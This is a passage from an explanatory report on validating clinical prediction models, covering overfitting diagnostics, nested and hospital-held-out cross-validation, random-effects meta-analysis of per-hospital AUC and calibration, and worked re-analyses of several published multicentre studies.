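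The manual's own example, which uses three folds to predict whether each of 74 cars is foreign, has this problem. A model with 5,000 trees has an AUC of 1 on its training data and 0.89 in cross-validation, with a spread of 0.074 across folds. Each fold contains about seven foreign and 17 domestic cars. The formula for sampling error gives 0.075 for a fold of that size, so the spread would be unremarkable even without overfitting. A simpler model with 50 trees has almost the same spread, 0.068.

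The manual bases its diagnosis on a different score, the log loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. The simpler model reduced the spread of the log loss from 2.76 to 0.74, but also its average from 2.47 to 0.89. The average is enough to diagnose the problem. Predicting a 30% chance of being foreign for every car, which is the share of foreign cars, would give a log loss of about 0.61, so both models did worse than a constant prediction even though they ranked the cars well.

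### Measures that do detect overfitting

The most direct measure of overfitting is the training score minus the cross-validated score, which estimates optimism. A large gap doesn't always mean that a model predicts badly, because some algorithms nearly always score close to 1 on their training data and can still predict well. In the Stata example, the model with the larger gap also had the higher cross-validated AUC. Comparing the model with a simpler one on left-out patients is a better test. If the simpler model scores higher, the complex model's extra flexibility is making its predictions worse.

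Bootstrapping gives another estimate of optimism, and it lets the team use all patients for the final model:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample and repeat the whole model-building procedure in it.
2. Score the new model on the bootstrap sample and on the original dataset.
3. Subtract the second score from the first.
4. Repeat several hundred times and average the differences.
5. Subtract this average from the final model's score on its own training data.

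If the final model has a training AUC of 0.94 and the average difference is 0.08, the corrected AUC is 0.86.

The calibration slope detects the extreme predictions that overfitting produces. The analyst takes the predicted risks p of patients who were not used for training and fits a logistic regression of their outcomes on the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A slope of 1 means that the predictions are spread out by the right amount, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of about 82%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have one of about 18%. Correcting the predictions to these true risks would not change the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order.

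None of these measures is reliable if the team used the test patients to choose predictors or settings. Cory-Wright and Gómez cite an experiment in which the outcome labels were random, so every classifier's true error rate was 50%. The best of 100,000 classifiers, chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation, had an average cross-validated error rate of 16.8%. With so many candidates, some do well on the left-out cases by luck, and those are the ones selected. A small spread does not rule this out, because a candidate that was lucky in every fold looks both accurate and consistent.

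The solution is to choose predictors and settings separately inside each training set, using a second cross-validation there, so that the outer test fold plays no part in the choice. Cory-Wright and Gómez used 13 real datasets to compare ordinary cross-validation with their own procedure, which adds an outer loop and also penalises unstable models. For decision trees, the error from ordinary cross-validation was on average 10.3% below the selected model's error on test data, while the estimate from their procedure was 0.2% above it.

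### Overfitting to the training hospitals

A model can also overfit to the training hospitals by relying on patterns that are real and repeatable there but absent elsewhere, such as a scanner mark that happens to go with a high event rate. The hospital-only model with an AUC of 0.72 is an extreme case.

Shuffled cross-validation can't detect overfitting to the training hospitals, because patterns specific to those hospitals recur in every test fold and raise the average without adding to the spread. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.93 on its training patients, 0.90 in shuffled cross-validation and 0.82 at new hospitals. Cross-validation shows the first drop of 0.03, but the further drop of 0.08 appears only when someone tests the model at other hospitals. Some of that further drop may come from a more difficult mix of patients there rather than from overfitting.

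Bootstrap optimism, the calibration slope and the stability of individual predictions also miss overfitting to the training hospitals if the analyst resamples or shuffles individual patients. Nearly every bootstrap sample includes patients from all the training hospitals, so the estimated optimism leaves out the hospital-specific part. The calibration slope in shuffled folds can be 1 for the same reason. A patient's predicted risk can stay the same across 1,000 bootstrap models if they all rely on features of the same scanner.

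Collecting more patients from the same hospitals reduces ordinary overfitting, because chance correlations weaken as the sample grows. But a scanner mark's correlation with the outcome is real within those hospitals, so more images only help the model learn it. Tuning can make this worse, because a team that picks the settings with the best score in shuffled cross-validation will tend to favour settings that let the model use hospital-specific patterns.

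### Consistent scores that fell on outside data

Cirolia, Gustafson and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether consistent cross-validation scores predict performance elsewhere. In *Performance of IBD machine learning classifiers varies across microbiome training data*, they used gut bacteria to distinguish people with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people. They had 697 samples from seven studies in five countries, and built five training sets of three studies each. For each training set, they tried seven types of model with thousands of settings.

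The average scores were consistent across training sets. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, had an average five-fold AUC between 0.863 and 0.898 for every training set. This is a stronger kind of consistency than a small spread between folds, because the training sets came from different combinations of studies, although some combinations overlapped.

The researchers then took the 13 best-scoring models of each type from each training set and tested them on studies left out of training. The median AUCs of the different model types fell from between 0.83 and 0.92 in cross-validation to between 0.68 and 0.76 on the left-out studies. Results also varied widely by study. The median AUC was 0.67 in the German study and 0.79 in the Chinese one, but it also ranged from 0.63 to 0.77 among three studies in the United States, so distance between countries doesn't explain the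 variation.

The way the models were chosen probably contributed to the fall, along with differences between studies. The researchers had picked the 13 models with the highest cross-validated AUCs from thousands, so those AUCs were partly due to luck. The groups here are also whole studies, whose laboratory methods can differ more than those of hospitals in one network.

The cross-validation scores were still useful for comparing types of model, because the ranking of the types changed less on the outside studies than the scores did. Gradient boosting and random forests scored best in cross-validation and also on the outside studies, with medians of 0.76 and 0.74.

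### What a small spread does show

A small spread shows that the result doesn't depend on one lucky split. If a team divides its data once and reports an AUC of 0.90, readers can't tell whether another division would have given 0.80. Scores between 0.89 and 0.91 on all five folds show that it would not have for the patients in the dataset. This is an advantage over a single split, especially when a team could have tried several splits and reported the best.

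The individual fold scores can also reveal problems. In the Stata example, the log loss was 0.81 and 0.94 in two folds and 5.65 in the third. The model misclassified only four of the 25 cars in that third fold, so most of the loss must come from a few cars for which it gave the correct class a probability near zero. In clinical data, an outlying fold might contain wrongly coded records, unusual patients or very few patients with the outcome.

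Some researchers interpret a small spread cautiously. In *Development and internal validation of a machine learning model*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the pooled records of 1,317 patients at two hospitals in one Chinese province to predict brain infections after a cerebral haemorrhage. Ten-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.933 ± 0.019. They call this an internal robustness check rather than an "unbiased estimate of generalizable performance", because they had chosen the predictors before making the folds. They also say that the model's performance outside the two hospitals remains uncertain.

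Their caution was justified. Their test-set figures are consistent with each other only if about 65% of the test records were infections, compared with 12.5% of the real patients. The step that added artificial cases to balance the data therefore seems to have been applied to the test set. If it was also applied to the cross-validation folds, the training data could have included artificial copies of test patients, which would raise all ten scores together. In another analysis in the same paper, the model's predicted risks had an AUC of only 0.780.

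Ben Ali, Mporas and colleagues (2026) are similarly careful in *Early vs late fusion of qMIDS with machine learning based classifiers*, which covers models that diagnose oral cancer from gene activity. They describe a small spread across folds and converging learning curves as "supportive rather than definitive evidence against overfitting", partly because two of their four cohorts have only 33 and 35 samples.

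They also tested models across cohorts. In British samples, a model that used only the genes had a cross-validated AUC of 0.942, and one that also used an established malignancy score had 0.950. On 48 samples from North India, the best British-trained model with only the genes had an AUC of 0.797, while the best one with the malignancy score had 0.957. The Indian cohort is small, so these figures are imprecise, but cross-validation within the British cohort had shown a difference of only 0.008 between the two kinds of model.

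### What to check for each pattern of scores

The table lists common patterns from shuffled cross-validation. Most have several possible explanations, and the fold scores alone can't decide between them.

| Observed pattern | What it is compatible with | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| High average, small spread | A good model; overfitting to the training hospitals; leakage; lucky choice of settings | Whether all choices were made inside the folds; AUC within each hospital; performance at left-out hospitals |
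| Spread far below sampling error | Luck; duplicate or artificial records; a mistake in calculating the scores | Number of patients with the outcome per fold; the code that makes and scores the folds |
| Large spread, few patients with the outcome per fold | A sound model with noisy scores; an unstable model | Expected sampling error; optimism; calibration slope |
| Large spread, many patients with the outcome per fold | Unstable training; folds that contain different hospitals or periods | How the software made the folds; scores after retraining with other random choices |
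| One outlying fold | Chance; coding errors; unusual patients; a few very confident mistakes | The records and largest errors in that fold |
| Training score far above the cross-validated score | Harmful overfitting; an algorithm that always fits its training data closely | Whether a simpler model does better on left-out patients; calibration slope |
| Training and cross-validated scores close together, small spread | Little overfitting to individual patients; possible overfitting to hospitals | Performance at left-out hospitals |
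| Same average score after every retraining | Stable individual risks; individual risks that vary but cancel out in the average | Each patient's range of risks over bootstrap samples and random choices |

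## How is a model tested on hospitals left out of training?

Each fold in hospital-held-out cross-validation is one whole hospital, so the method gives a separate set of scores for each hospital. The analyst then uses these sets of scores, often only five or six, to estimate how well the model would do in a hospital outside the study.

### Where the method comes from

Royston, Parmar and Sylvester (2004), in *Construction and validation of a prognostic model across several studies*, proposed the method for survival models. Using data from several studies of superficial bladder cancer, they left out one study at a time, fitted a model to the others, and measured how well it separated patients with good and bad prognoses in the omitted study. They then built the final model from all the studies. The name "internal-external cross-validation" fits because all the data belong to one project, but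 each test uses a study that was not used to fit the model.

Researchers were slow to adopt internal-external validation. In *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis*, Ahmed, Debray and colleagues (2014) reviewed 15 articles that had pooled patient records from several studies to build a prediction model, and only two used the method. By the end of 2012, only nine articles that cited the 2004 paper had developed a prediction model. In 2016, the statisticians Ewout Steyerberg and Frank Harrell argued that prediction models need internal, internal-external and external validation. Researchers still adapt their diagram of the method.

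### The procedure

With the six hospitals from the sepsis example, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Set aside all patients from hospital A.
2. Repeat every modelling step on the other five hospitals, including filling in missing values, rescaling and choosing predictors.
3. Choose the model's settings by a second cross-validation within those five hospitals, again leaving out one whole hospital at a time.
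4. Train a model with the chosen settings on all five hospitals, predict the risks of hospital A's patients, and compute the AUC and calibration there.
5. Do the same for hospitals B to F.
6. Build the final model by repeating steps 2 and 3 on all six hospitals and training on all their patients.

The inner cross-validation in step 3 makes the procedure slow. With 20 candidate settings, each rotation trains 100 models to choose the settings and one more to test. The six rotations take 606 models in total, and producing the final model takes another 121.

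Some teams save time by shuffling patients in the inner folds. The score in hospital A is still fair, because none of its patients influenced the model. But the model may perform less well in new hospitals than it could have, because tuning on shuffled folds favours hospital-specific patterns.

Leaving out a hospital only at the last step is a more serious shortcut. If a team chooses its predictors using all six hospitals and then leaves out each hospital in turn only when fitting the final model, hospital A's outcomes have already helped to choose the predictors in the model tested on hospital A. *Development and validation of clinical prediction models for personalized renal function monitoring* (2026), a study protocol for patients with heart failure in England, avoids this. The researchers plan to fill in missing values, transform variables and select predictors separately within each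 training set.

### Hospital, hospital group or region

The best unit to leave out depends on where the model will be used next. If it will be used at a single new hospital, the natural unit is one hospital. If several hospitals share a laboratory and a record system, the analyst should leave them out together.

Some teams leave out whole regions. Collins and colleagues give the example of ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts which adults with acute covid-19 will deteriorate. Its developers had data on 74,944 patients from nine UK regions and left out one region at a time. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region.

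This is good evidence that the model ranks patients about equally well in different parts of the UK. It is weaker evidence about single hospitals, because each region's score combines many of them. If the hospitals' true AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.04 and each region's score were the average of 20 unrelated hospitals, the regional scores would have a standard deviation of only about 0.009. But leaving out a region also removes neighbouring hospitals that exchange patients and staff, which makes each test more independent of the training data.

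Researchers can also group hospitals to answer a particular question. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* (2026) used Norway's four health regions as groups and put private hospitals in a fifth. Leaving out the fifth group tests whether a model trained without private hospitals works in them.

Leaving out larger units also means fewer tests. Ahmed and colleagues cite a tentative minimum of four or five studies for the method. Wynants and colleagues reviewed 50 multicentre studies. Among those that reported the number of centres, the median was ten, but at least a quarter had three or fewer.

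### Small hospitals and missing outcomes

A model's score at a small hospital is imprecise. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* (2026) describes a model for haemodialysis patients at four centres with 70 to 100 patients each. The AUCs at the held-out centres were 0.46, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.79, and the calibration slopes ranged from 0.06 to 1.99. In a test with 20 patients who have the outcome and 60 who don't, an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.07, so part of this variation is probably noise. The results don't establish which centres the model suits, but they do show that it isn't reliable enough to use at a new centre.

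Measuring a model's calibration takes more patients than measuring how well it ranks them. In *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction*, van de Meent, Bel and colleagues (2025) calculated that they would need 352 patients in each left-out hospital for the AUC, 848 for the ratio of observed to expected events and 1,816 for the calibration slope. Their largest hospital had 416 patients, which was enough for the AUC but not for either calibration measure.

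The analyst can merge similar small hospitals into a single unit, keep them separate but give their scores less weight in the summary, or train on all hospitals but test only in the larger ones. Ahmed and colleagues describe a project on traumatic brain injury that had data from 11 studies and tested its models only in the eight with more than 500 patients. If small hospitals differ from large ones, results from the larger ones are weak evidence of how well the model works in small ones. The analyst should decide how to handle small hospitals before seeing the scores, because otherwise they could drop the hospitals where the model failed.

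If nobody in a hospital has the outcome, the model's AUC and calibration slope are undefined there. The hospital's patients can still help train the models tested on other hospitals, and they still provide some evidence about calibration. Suppose the predicted risks of 60 patients add up to 4.2 expected events, and none occurs. If the predictions were right, the chance of this would be 1% to 2%. Leaving such hospitals out of the results would make calibration look more uniform than it is, because they tend to have the lowest event rates.

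A study can also have too few patients without the condition. *Feasibility of diagnosing major depressive disorder* (2026) tested blood and urine markers on each of three cohorts in turn, but used the same control group in every training set and every test set. Each test therefore compared new patients with controls already used to train the model, which may have made the AUCs too high.

### Which baseline risk to use in a new hospital

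In a logistic regression, the intercept sets the baseline risk:

log odds of the outcome = α_k + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The x values are the predictors, the β values are their weights, and α_k is the intercept of hospital k. Ahmed and colleagues recommend a separate intercept for each study or hospital, because baseline risks often differ. Ten of the 15 articles they reviewed ignored these differences. But a model with an intercept for each training hospital has none for a left-out hospital, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one:

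- Use one common intercept from the start. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* (2026) calls its model "hospital-agnostic", and tests it on each of four hospitals in turn.
- Use the average of the training hospitals' intercepts.
- Use the intercept of the training hospital that most resembles the new one. The brain injury project used the intercept of a trial with typical death rates.
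- Adjust the intercept to the event rate in the new hospital, if it is known.
- Estimate the intercept from the new hospital's own patients.

Adjusting a model's intercept to a new hospital's event rate can go wrong. If the event rate is 10% in the training hospitals and 20% in the new one, adding 0.81 to the intercept roughly makes up the difference, provided the patients are otherwise similar. But if the new hospital's rate is higher because its patients are older, and age is already a predictor, the adjustment counts age twice.

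The test should set the model's intercept the same way new hospitals will. If the analyst estimates the intercept from the outcomes of all the left-out patients, the average predicted risk will automatically match their event rate. This result wouldn't apply to a hospital that starts using the model without local data. If new hospitals will have some local data, the analyst can estimate the intercept from 200 randomly chosen patients in the left-out hospital and test the model on the rest.

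The choice of intercept doesn't affect the AUC within the left-out hospital, because changing the intercept doesn't change how the model ranks patients. AUCs alone therefore can't show whether a paper's rule for choosing the intercept works.

### Scores for each hospital

For each left-out hospital, the analyst should report the AUC and at least two measures of calibration, all with confidence intervals.

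Calibration-in-the-large shows whether the predicted risks are right on average. The analyst fits this equation to the left-out patients, where p is the predicted risk:

log odds of the outcome = a + log(p/(1 − p))

The value of a should be 0, and a positive value means that the model underestimates risk. For example, if a is 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of about 15%. The ratio of observed to expected events measures much the same thing.

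A similar equation multiplies log(p/(1 − p)) by a coefficient, the calibration slope, which is below 1 when the predicted risks are too extreme. Some papers report the intercept of this second equation as the "calibration intercept", but it doesn't show whether the average predicted risk is right unless the slope is close to 1.

### Combining the scores

A random-effects meta-analysis separates real differences between hospitals from sampling error. It treats each hospital's score as

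y_k = μ + u_k + e_k

where μ is the average performance over all hospitals of this kind, u_k is hospital k's true difference from that average, and e_k is sampling error. The true differences u_k have a standard deviation of τ, and e_k has the standard error s_k.

AUCs can't exceed 1, so analysts usually convert them to the logit scale first, using y = log(AUC/(1 − AUC)). Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021) do this in *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*. They also take the logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio and leave the calibration slope untransformed.

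The calculation for K hospitals starts with the weights w_k = 1/s_k² and the weighted average ȳ of the scores:

Q = Σ w_k (y_k − ȳ)²

I² = (Q − (K − 1)) / Q

τ² = (Q − (K − 1)) / (Σw_k − Σw_k²/Σw_k)

If all hospitals had the same true performance, Q would be about K − 1 on average. I² is the share of the variation in scores that sampling error doesn't explain. If the formula for I² or τ² gives a negative number, the value is set to 0. This formula for τ², due to DerSimonian and Laird, is one of several in use.

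The estimate of μ is then a new average, with weights 1/(s_k² + τ²). Its standard error, SE, is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of these weights. There are two intervals around this average:

95% confidence interval = μ ± 1.96 × SE

95% prediction interval = μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom. It is 3.18 for five hospitals and close to 1.96 for hundreds.

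The confidence interval shows how precisely the study has estimated average performance. With enough hospitals it becomes very narrow, even if the model works well in some and badly in others. The prediction interval is a range for the true performance in one new hospital of the same kind. More hospitals can't make it much narrower than μ ± 1.96τ, because true performance varies that much between hospitals. Doctors at a seventh hospital therefore need the prediction interval.

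τ, not I², measures how much hospitals differ, because I² also depends on the standard error of each hospital's estimate. A τ of 0.05 on the logit scale corresponds to less than 0.01 in AUC for a model with an AUC of 0.85, but I² will be about 86% if the hospitals are so large that every standard error is 0.02. If τ is six times as large, at 0.3, but the hospitals are small and the standard errors are 0.6, I² will be about 20%.

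### A worked example from Beijing

In *Prediction of severe sepsis-associated acute kidney injury incorporating immune-inflammatory profiles* (2026), Guo, Li and colleagues followed 1,715 patients with sepsis in the intensive care units of five academic hospitals in Beijing, 670 of whom developed severe kidney injury. They built a random forest with nine predictors and tested it on each hospital in turn. They concluded that its performance was consistent across the hospitals and "independent of site-specific factors".

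The mean AUC is 0.900, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.863 to 0.938 according to the paper's results table. The abstract calls this interval a "range", but the five AUCs range from 0.875 to 0.951.

The random-effects meta-analysis below uses the AUCs and intervals that Guo and colleagues published, but they didn't do this analysis themselves. Each standard error is the distance between the two ends of the interval on the logit scale, divided by 3.92. The numbers of events are also calculated, from the published sensitivity, specificity and precision at each hospital, and they add up to the reported 670.

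| Left-out hospital | Patients (events) | AUC (95% interval) | Logit of AUC | Standard error | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 601 (250) | 0.884 (0.857–0.909) | 2.03 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 452 (171) | 0.875 (0.842–0.908) | 1.95 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 193 (83) | 0.951 (0.921–0.975) | 2.97 | 0.31 | 7.99 |
| 4 | 309 (119) | 0.887 (0.849–0.920) | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 160 (47) | 0.904 (0.852–0.949) | 2.24 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

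The contributions sum to a Q of 9.4, compared with the 4 expected if the hospitals did not differ. Chance alone would produce a Q at least this large about 5% of the time. I² is 57% and τ is 0.22, which corresponds to about 0.02 in AUC.

The random-effects average is 2.16 with a standard error of 0.135. Converted back, this is an AUC of 0.897, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.870 to 0.919. The prediction interval is

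2.16 ± 3.18 × √(0.049 + 0.018) = 1.34 to 2.99

or an AUC of 0.79 to 0.95. The data are therefore compatible with a new hospital where the model ranks patients much less well than in any of these five.

This doesn't mean the model is likely to do so badly. Hospital 3 accounts for 85% of Q, and the model did unusually well there. The random-effects formula assumes that true performance follows a normal distribution on the logit scale, so one unusually good hospital also makes unusually bad ones look more likely. Without hospital 3, the estimated τ would be 0 and the prediction interval would be 0.84 to 0.92. But there is no good reason to leave hospital 3 out, and four hospitals are too few to conclude that the true τ is 0.

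The interval is also wide because five hospitals give little information about τ. If τ were known to be 0.22, the prediction interval would run from 0.84 to 0.94, but values from 0 to about 1.2 are compatible with the data at the 95% level. A τ of 0 would mean that the model performs equally well at every hospital, and a τ of 1.2 would mean that AUCs near 0.7 are common. "Consistent" fairly describes the four hospitals with AUCs between 0.875 and 0.904, but the study can't show that performance is independent of the site.

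The way the researchers chose the predictors may also have raised the scores. They started with 71 variables and selected nine using a random 80% of patients from all five hospitals. They describe retraining the model on the other four hospitals in each rotation, but they don't mention choosing the predictors again. If they didn't, data from each left-out hospital had already influenced which predictors the model used. The effect may be small, because strong predictors such as a history of kidney disease would probably have been chosen anyway. Finding out would require repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of predictors, with each hospital left out in turn.

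The hospital-by-hospital results also don't include a measure of calibration. In the random 20% of patients set aside from all five hospitals, the calibration slope was 1.21, so the predicted risks were not extreme enough. It is unknown whether the predicted risks were too high or too low in particular hospitals.

### When ranking transfers and predicted risks don't

van de Meent and colleagues did report calibration for each hospital. They studied 1,453 pregnancies at six Dutch hospitals in which the baby was growing too slowly before 32 weeks. Their model predicts whether the baby will die or have a serious complication, which happened in 38.5% of cases. The summary of the six held-out tests was:

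| Measure | Average (95% confidence interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 (0.80 to 0.85) | 0% |
| Calibration slope | 0.95 (0.86 to 1.05) | 0% |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0.04 (−0.42 to 0.50) | 83% |

The model ranked pregnancies by risk about equally well at every hospital, as far as data from such small hospitals can show, but its average predicted risk was wrong at some of them. The AUCs alone would not have revealed these errors. The average of 0.04 is misleadingly close to 0 because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

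The published interval allows a rough estimate of τ for calibration-in-the-large. If the six hospitals' estimates were about equally precise, τ would be between 0.4 and 0.5. For a pregnancy with a predicted risk of 38.5%, the actual risk would be about 50% in a hospital one τ above the average and about 29% in a hospital one τ below. A difference this large matters because the researchers suggest that the model could help parents decide whether to choose active treatment.

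Most of the variation came from Groningen, and the researchers suggest that its small sample of 147 pregnancies may explain this. Sample size isn't a sufficient explanation, because I² already allows for the larger sampling error of small hospitals, and Zwolle contributed less of the variation with only 60 pregnancies. A real difference in baseline risk, treatment or recording at Groningen is at least as plausible.

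When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the three largest hospitals, I² fell to 0%. In the abstract, they report the similar results in these three hospitals but not the variation across all six. Three hospitals give little information about how much hospitals vary, and a new hospital could just as well resemble Groningen.

As in Beijing, the left-out hospitals probably influenced the choice of predictors. The researchers used all the data to reduce 27 candidate predictors to 14, and they report that the test on the left-out hospitals used the final predictors.

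### What 225 practices make possible

With many units, the estimate of τ becomes much more precise. Takada and colleagues predicted heart failure from the records of about 870,000 people aged 55 or over at 225 English general practices, leaving out one practice at a time. The median practice had 197 people who developed heart failure, but the smallest number at any practice was three.

A model with eight predictors gave these results:

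| Measure | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (a version for time-to-event data) | 0.808 | 0.804–0.812 | 0.756–0.852 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio at five years | 0.95 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.64–1.41 |
| Calibration slope | 1.02 | 1.01–1.04 | 0.83–1.21 |

The prediction interval for the AUC is 12 times as wide as the confidence interval. Average performance is known almost exactly, but the AUC in a new practice could still be as low as 0.76 or as high as 0.85. The observed-to-expected ratio varies even more. If the model predicts a five-year risk of 10%, the actual risk could be from about 6% to 14%, depending on the practice. Takada and colleagues conclude that local adjustment may be unavoidable no matter how much data the developers have.

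Some of the variation in AUC probably reflects case mix rather than the model, because the spread of predicted risks differed between practices.

So many practices also make it possible to compare models by how evenly they perform:

| Model | AUC | τ of AUC (logit scale) | τ of observed-to-expected ratio (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 predictors, 4 coefficients | 0.792 | 0.145 | 0.239 |
| 8 predictors, 8 coefficients | 0.808 | 0.156 | 0.200 |
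| 8 predictors with curves and interactions, 66 coefficients | 0.806 | 0.180 | 0.251 |

The most complex model ranked people no better than the one with eight coefficients, and its performance varied more between practices. Takada and colleagues warn that adding predictors increased the variation in AUC, but going from four predictors to eight raised τ only from 0.145 to 0.156 and made the observed-to-expected ratios more alike. The eight-coefficient model looks like the best of the three.

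Missing data could have favoured the simpler models. Cholesterol was missing for 72% of people, and the method for filling in missing values didn't allow for curves or interactions. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison in a stroke trial with 16,280 patients from 14 countries and little missing data. The complex models ranked patients no better in that trial either.

### Uncertainty that the formulas leave out

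The meta-analysis treats the hospitals' scores as independent, but the training sets overlap, as they do with shuffled folds. In Beijing, hospital 1 supplied 35% of the patients and was in four of the five training sets, so anything unusual about its data could have affected all four of the resulting scores. The published intervals account only for the sampling of test patients, so they leave out this shared influence.

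Geras and Sutton prove that the variance of the average score has no unbiased estimator in this design either. As in Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem for shuffled folds, the proof is about scores that are averages over patients, such as the squared error. With K hospitals of M patients each, the variance is:

Var = [ Σσ_k²/M + Σω_k(M − 1)/M + Σγ_kl ] / K²

The symbols mean the same as in Bengio and Grandvalet's formula, except that each hospital has its own variance σ_k² and covariance ω_k, and each pair of hospitals has its own covariance γ_kl. The last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different hospitals.

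The obstacle is also much the same. An estimator's weights on products of errors within hospital k must add up to 1/K² to get the right amounts of σ_k² and ω_k, but they must add up to 0 to remove the square of that hospital's average error.

Assuming that γ is zero gives a usable variance estimator for shuffled folds but a poor one when whole hospitals are left out, because the estimator then counts differences between the hospitals' average errors as uncertainty. Its value therefore doesn't approach zero even with unlimited patients. On the Amazon reviews, with product categories in place of hospitals, it greatly overestimated the variance when the categories were large.

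Geras and Sutton suggest two alternatives. The first adds up the ordinary sampling variances within each category and ignores the covariances, and its estimates on the reviews were consistently too small. The second doubles that figure and had almost no bias when there were many reviews per category. Doubling is a rule of thumb that worked on one dataset, so it may not suit hospital data.

In these experiments, the ten categories stayed the same and only the reviews changed. With hospitals as the categories, this variance therefore measures how much the average score would change with new patients from the same hospitals. Even a perfect estimate of it would not replace the prediction interval, because estimating how the model would do at a different hospital requires τ and the assumption that hospitals are independent draws from one distribution.

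No formula can predict how well a model will work in hospitals unlike all those in the study. Wynants and colleagues explain that good results in held-out specialist centres in one country are strong evidence that the model will work in other specialist centres there, but it still needs testing in general hospitals and in other countries. Readers often can't tell which hospitals are similar, because 23 of the 50 studies the team reviewed didn't describe the type of centre.

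The Beijing hospitals were also more alike than most. All five were academic centres in one city, and they followed a common protocol for the immune measurements that the model uses. They used antibodies and test kits from the same batches and checked their laboratories against shared reference samples every quarter. The prediction interval of 0.79 to 0.95 therefore does not apply to a hospital that measures the same markers with other kits.

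## How much does performance fall in hospitals the model has not seen?

A model's AUC is usually lower in new hospitals than in familiar ones, with falls ranging from about 0.02 to 0.11 in the recent studies below. Few of these studies compare hospital-held-out cross-validation directly with shuffled cross-validation. Some replace shuffled cross-validation with a single random split or the score on the training data, and part of a fall can have causes other than the hospital being new.

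### Three comparisons from 2026

*Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used records of 21,395 patients from seven hospitals in Sichuan, China. Its model predicts which of 21 pathogens a patient with a respiratory infection carries. The model uses 15 predictors that staff know before any laboratory result, such as age, occupation and date. The main algorithm was XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting.

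The macro-AUC (the average of the AUCs for the individual pathogens) was 0.770 on a random fifth of the patients. It averaged 0.684 when the researchers held out each hospital in turn. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the model lost about a third of its ability to rank patients better than chance. Smaller training sets can't explain the drop, because the models tested on held-out hospitals were trained on more patients (over 18,000) than the model tested on the random fifth (17,116).

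The F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell by 31% in hospitals the model had not seen, from 0.155 to 0.107. Shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave an F1 of 0.148, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 across folds. The standard deviation across the held-out hospitals was 0.029, about 19 times as large.

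F1 is hard to compare between hospitals because it tends to be lower where the condition is rarer. The hospital in Nanchong had the second-highest AUC of the seven (0.735) but the second-lowest F1 (0.084). Across the seven, the rank correlation between AUC and F1 is about zero. The fall in AUC is therefore better evidence that the model ranks patients less well in new hospitals. All seven hospitals are in one province and follow the same surveillance protocol, so the fall could be larger elsewhere.

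Zhang, Cidan and colleagues (2026), in *CRC-TrustBench*, measured a smaller fall. They used gut bacteria to distinguish 897 people with colorectal cancer from 1,056 healthy people in 15 studies and ten countries. The data are grouped by study rather than by hospital, and laboratory methods may differ more between studies than between hospitals. With gradient boosting, the AUC was 0.874 on one random split, 0.827 on average when they held out a study, and 0.821 when they held out a country.

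The researchers also repeated the random split 30 times and got an average AUC of 0.857, with a standard deviation of 0.027. The original split, which had only 205 people in its test set, had therefore given a slightly high AUC by chance. Measured from the average of the 30 splits, the AUC falls by 0.030 in held-out studies instead of 0.047, so over a third of the apparent loss came from the choice of split. Chance could also have affected the result from the single random split in Sichuan, though probably less, because the test set there was about twenty times as large.

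Islam, Hanif and Kim (2026), in *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, forecast vital signs one hour ahead in the eICU intensive-care database. They held out each of ten randomly chosen hospitals in turn. The root mean squared error rose by 7.9% for ARIMA, a statistical method that extrapolates each vital sign from its own past, and by 12.8% for an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier hours.

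In new hospitals, the LSTM's error rose from 0.094 to 0.106, and ARIMA's rose from 0.279 to 0.301. The researchers infer that the LSTM is more sensitive to differences between hospitals because its error rose by a larger percentage. But the increase was smaller in absolute terms, and the LSTM was still the most accurate method in new hospitals. Neither increase isolates the effect of a new hospital, because the patients in the held-out hospitals were also new to the models. The standard test used the last 15% of each patient's stay, and the models had trained on earlier hours of the same stay.

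### Testing both estimates against a new source

Leinonen and colleagues tested directly which design better predicts performance in a new place. They set aside one of their five ECG sources as the "new" one and did the following with the other four:

1. Run shuffled four-fold cross-validation on the pooled ECGs.
2. Run cross-validation with one source held out at a time, which also gives four folds.
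3. Train a final model on all four sources.
4. Measure the final model's AUC in the source set aside, and subtract it from each of the two estimates.

A positive error means the estimate was too optimistic. They repeated this with each source set aside in turn, using four algorithms to recognise 16 heart conditions and normal rhythm. The total error in the table is the square root of the summed squares of the average error and its standard deviation (SD) over the five repetitions.

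| Algorithm | Shuffled: mean error (SD) | Shuffled: total error | Source held out: mean error (SD) | Source held out: total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 (0.113) | 0.159 | −0.006 (0.137) | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 (0.026) | 0.048 | −0.030 (0.034) | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 (0.041) | 0.062 | +0.001 (0.045) | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 (0.033) | 0.076 | +0.004 (0.026) | 0.026 |

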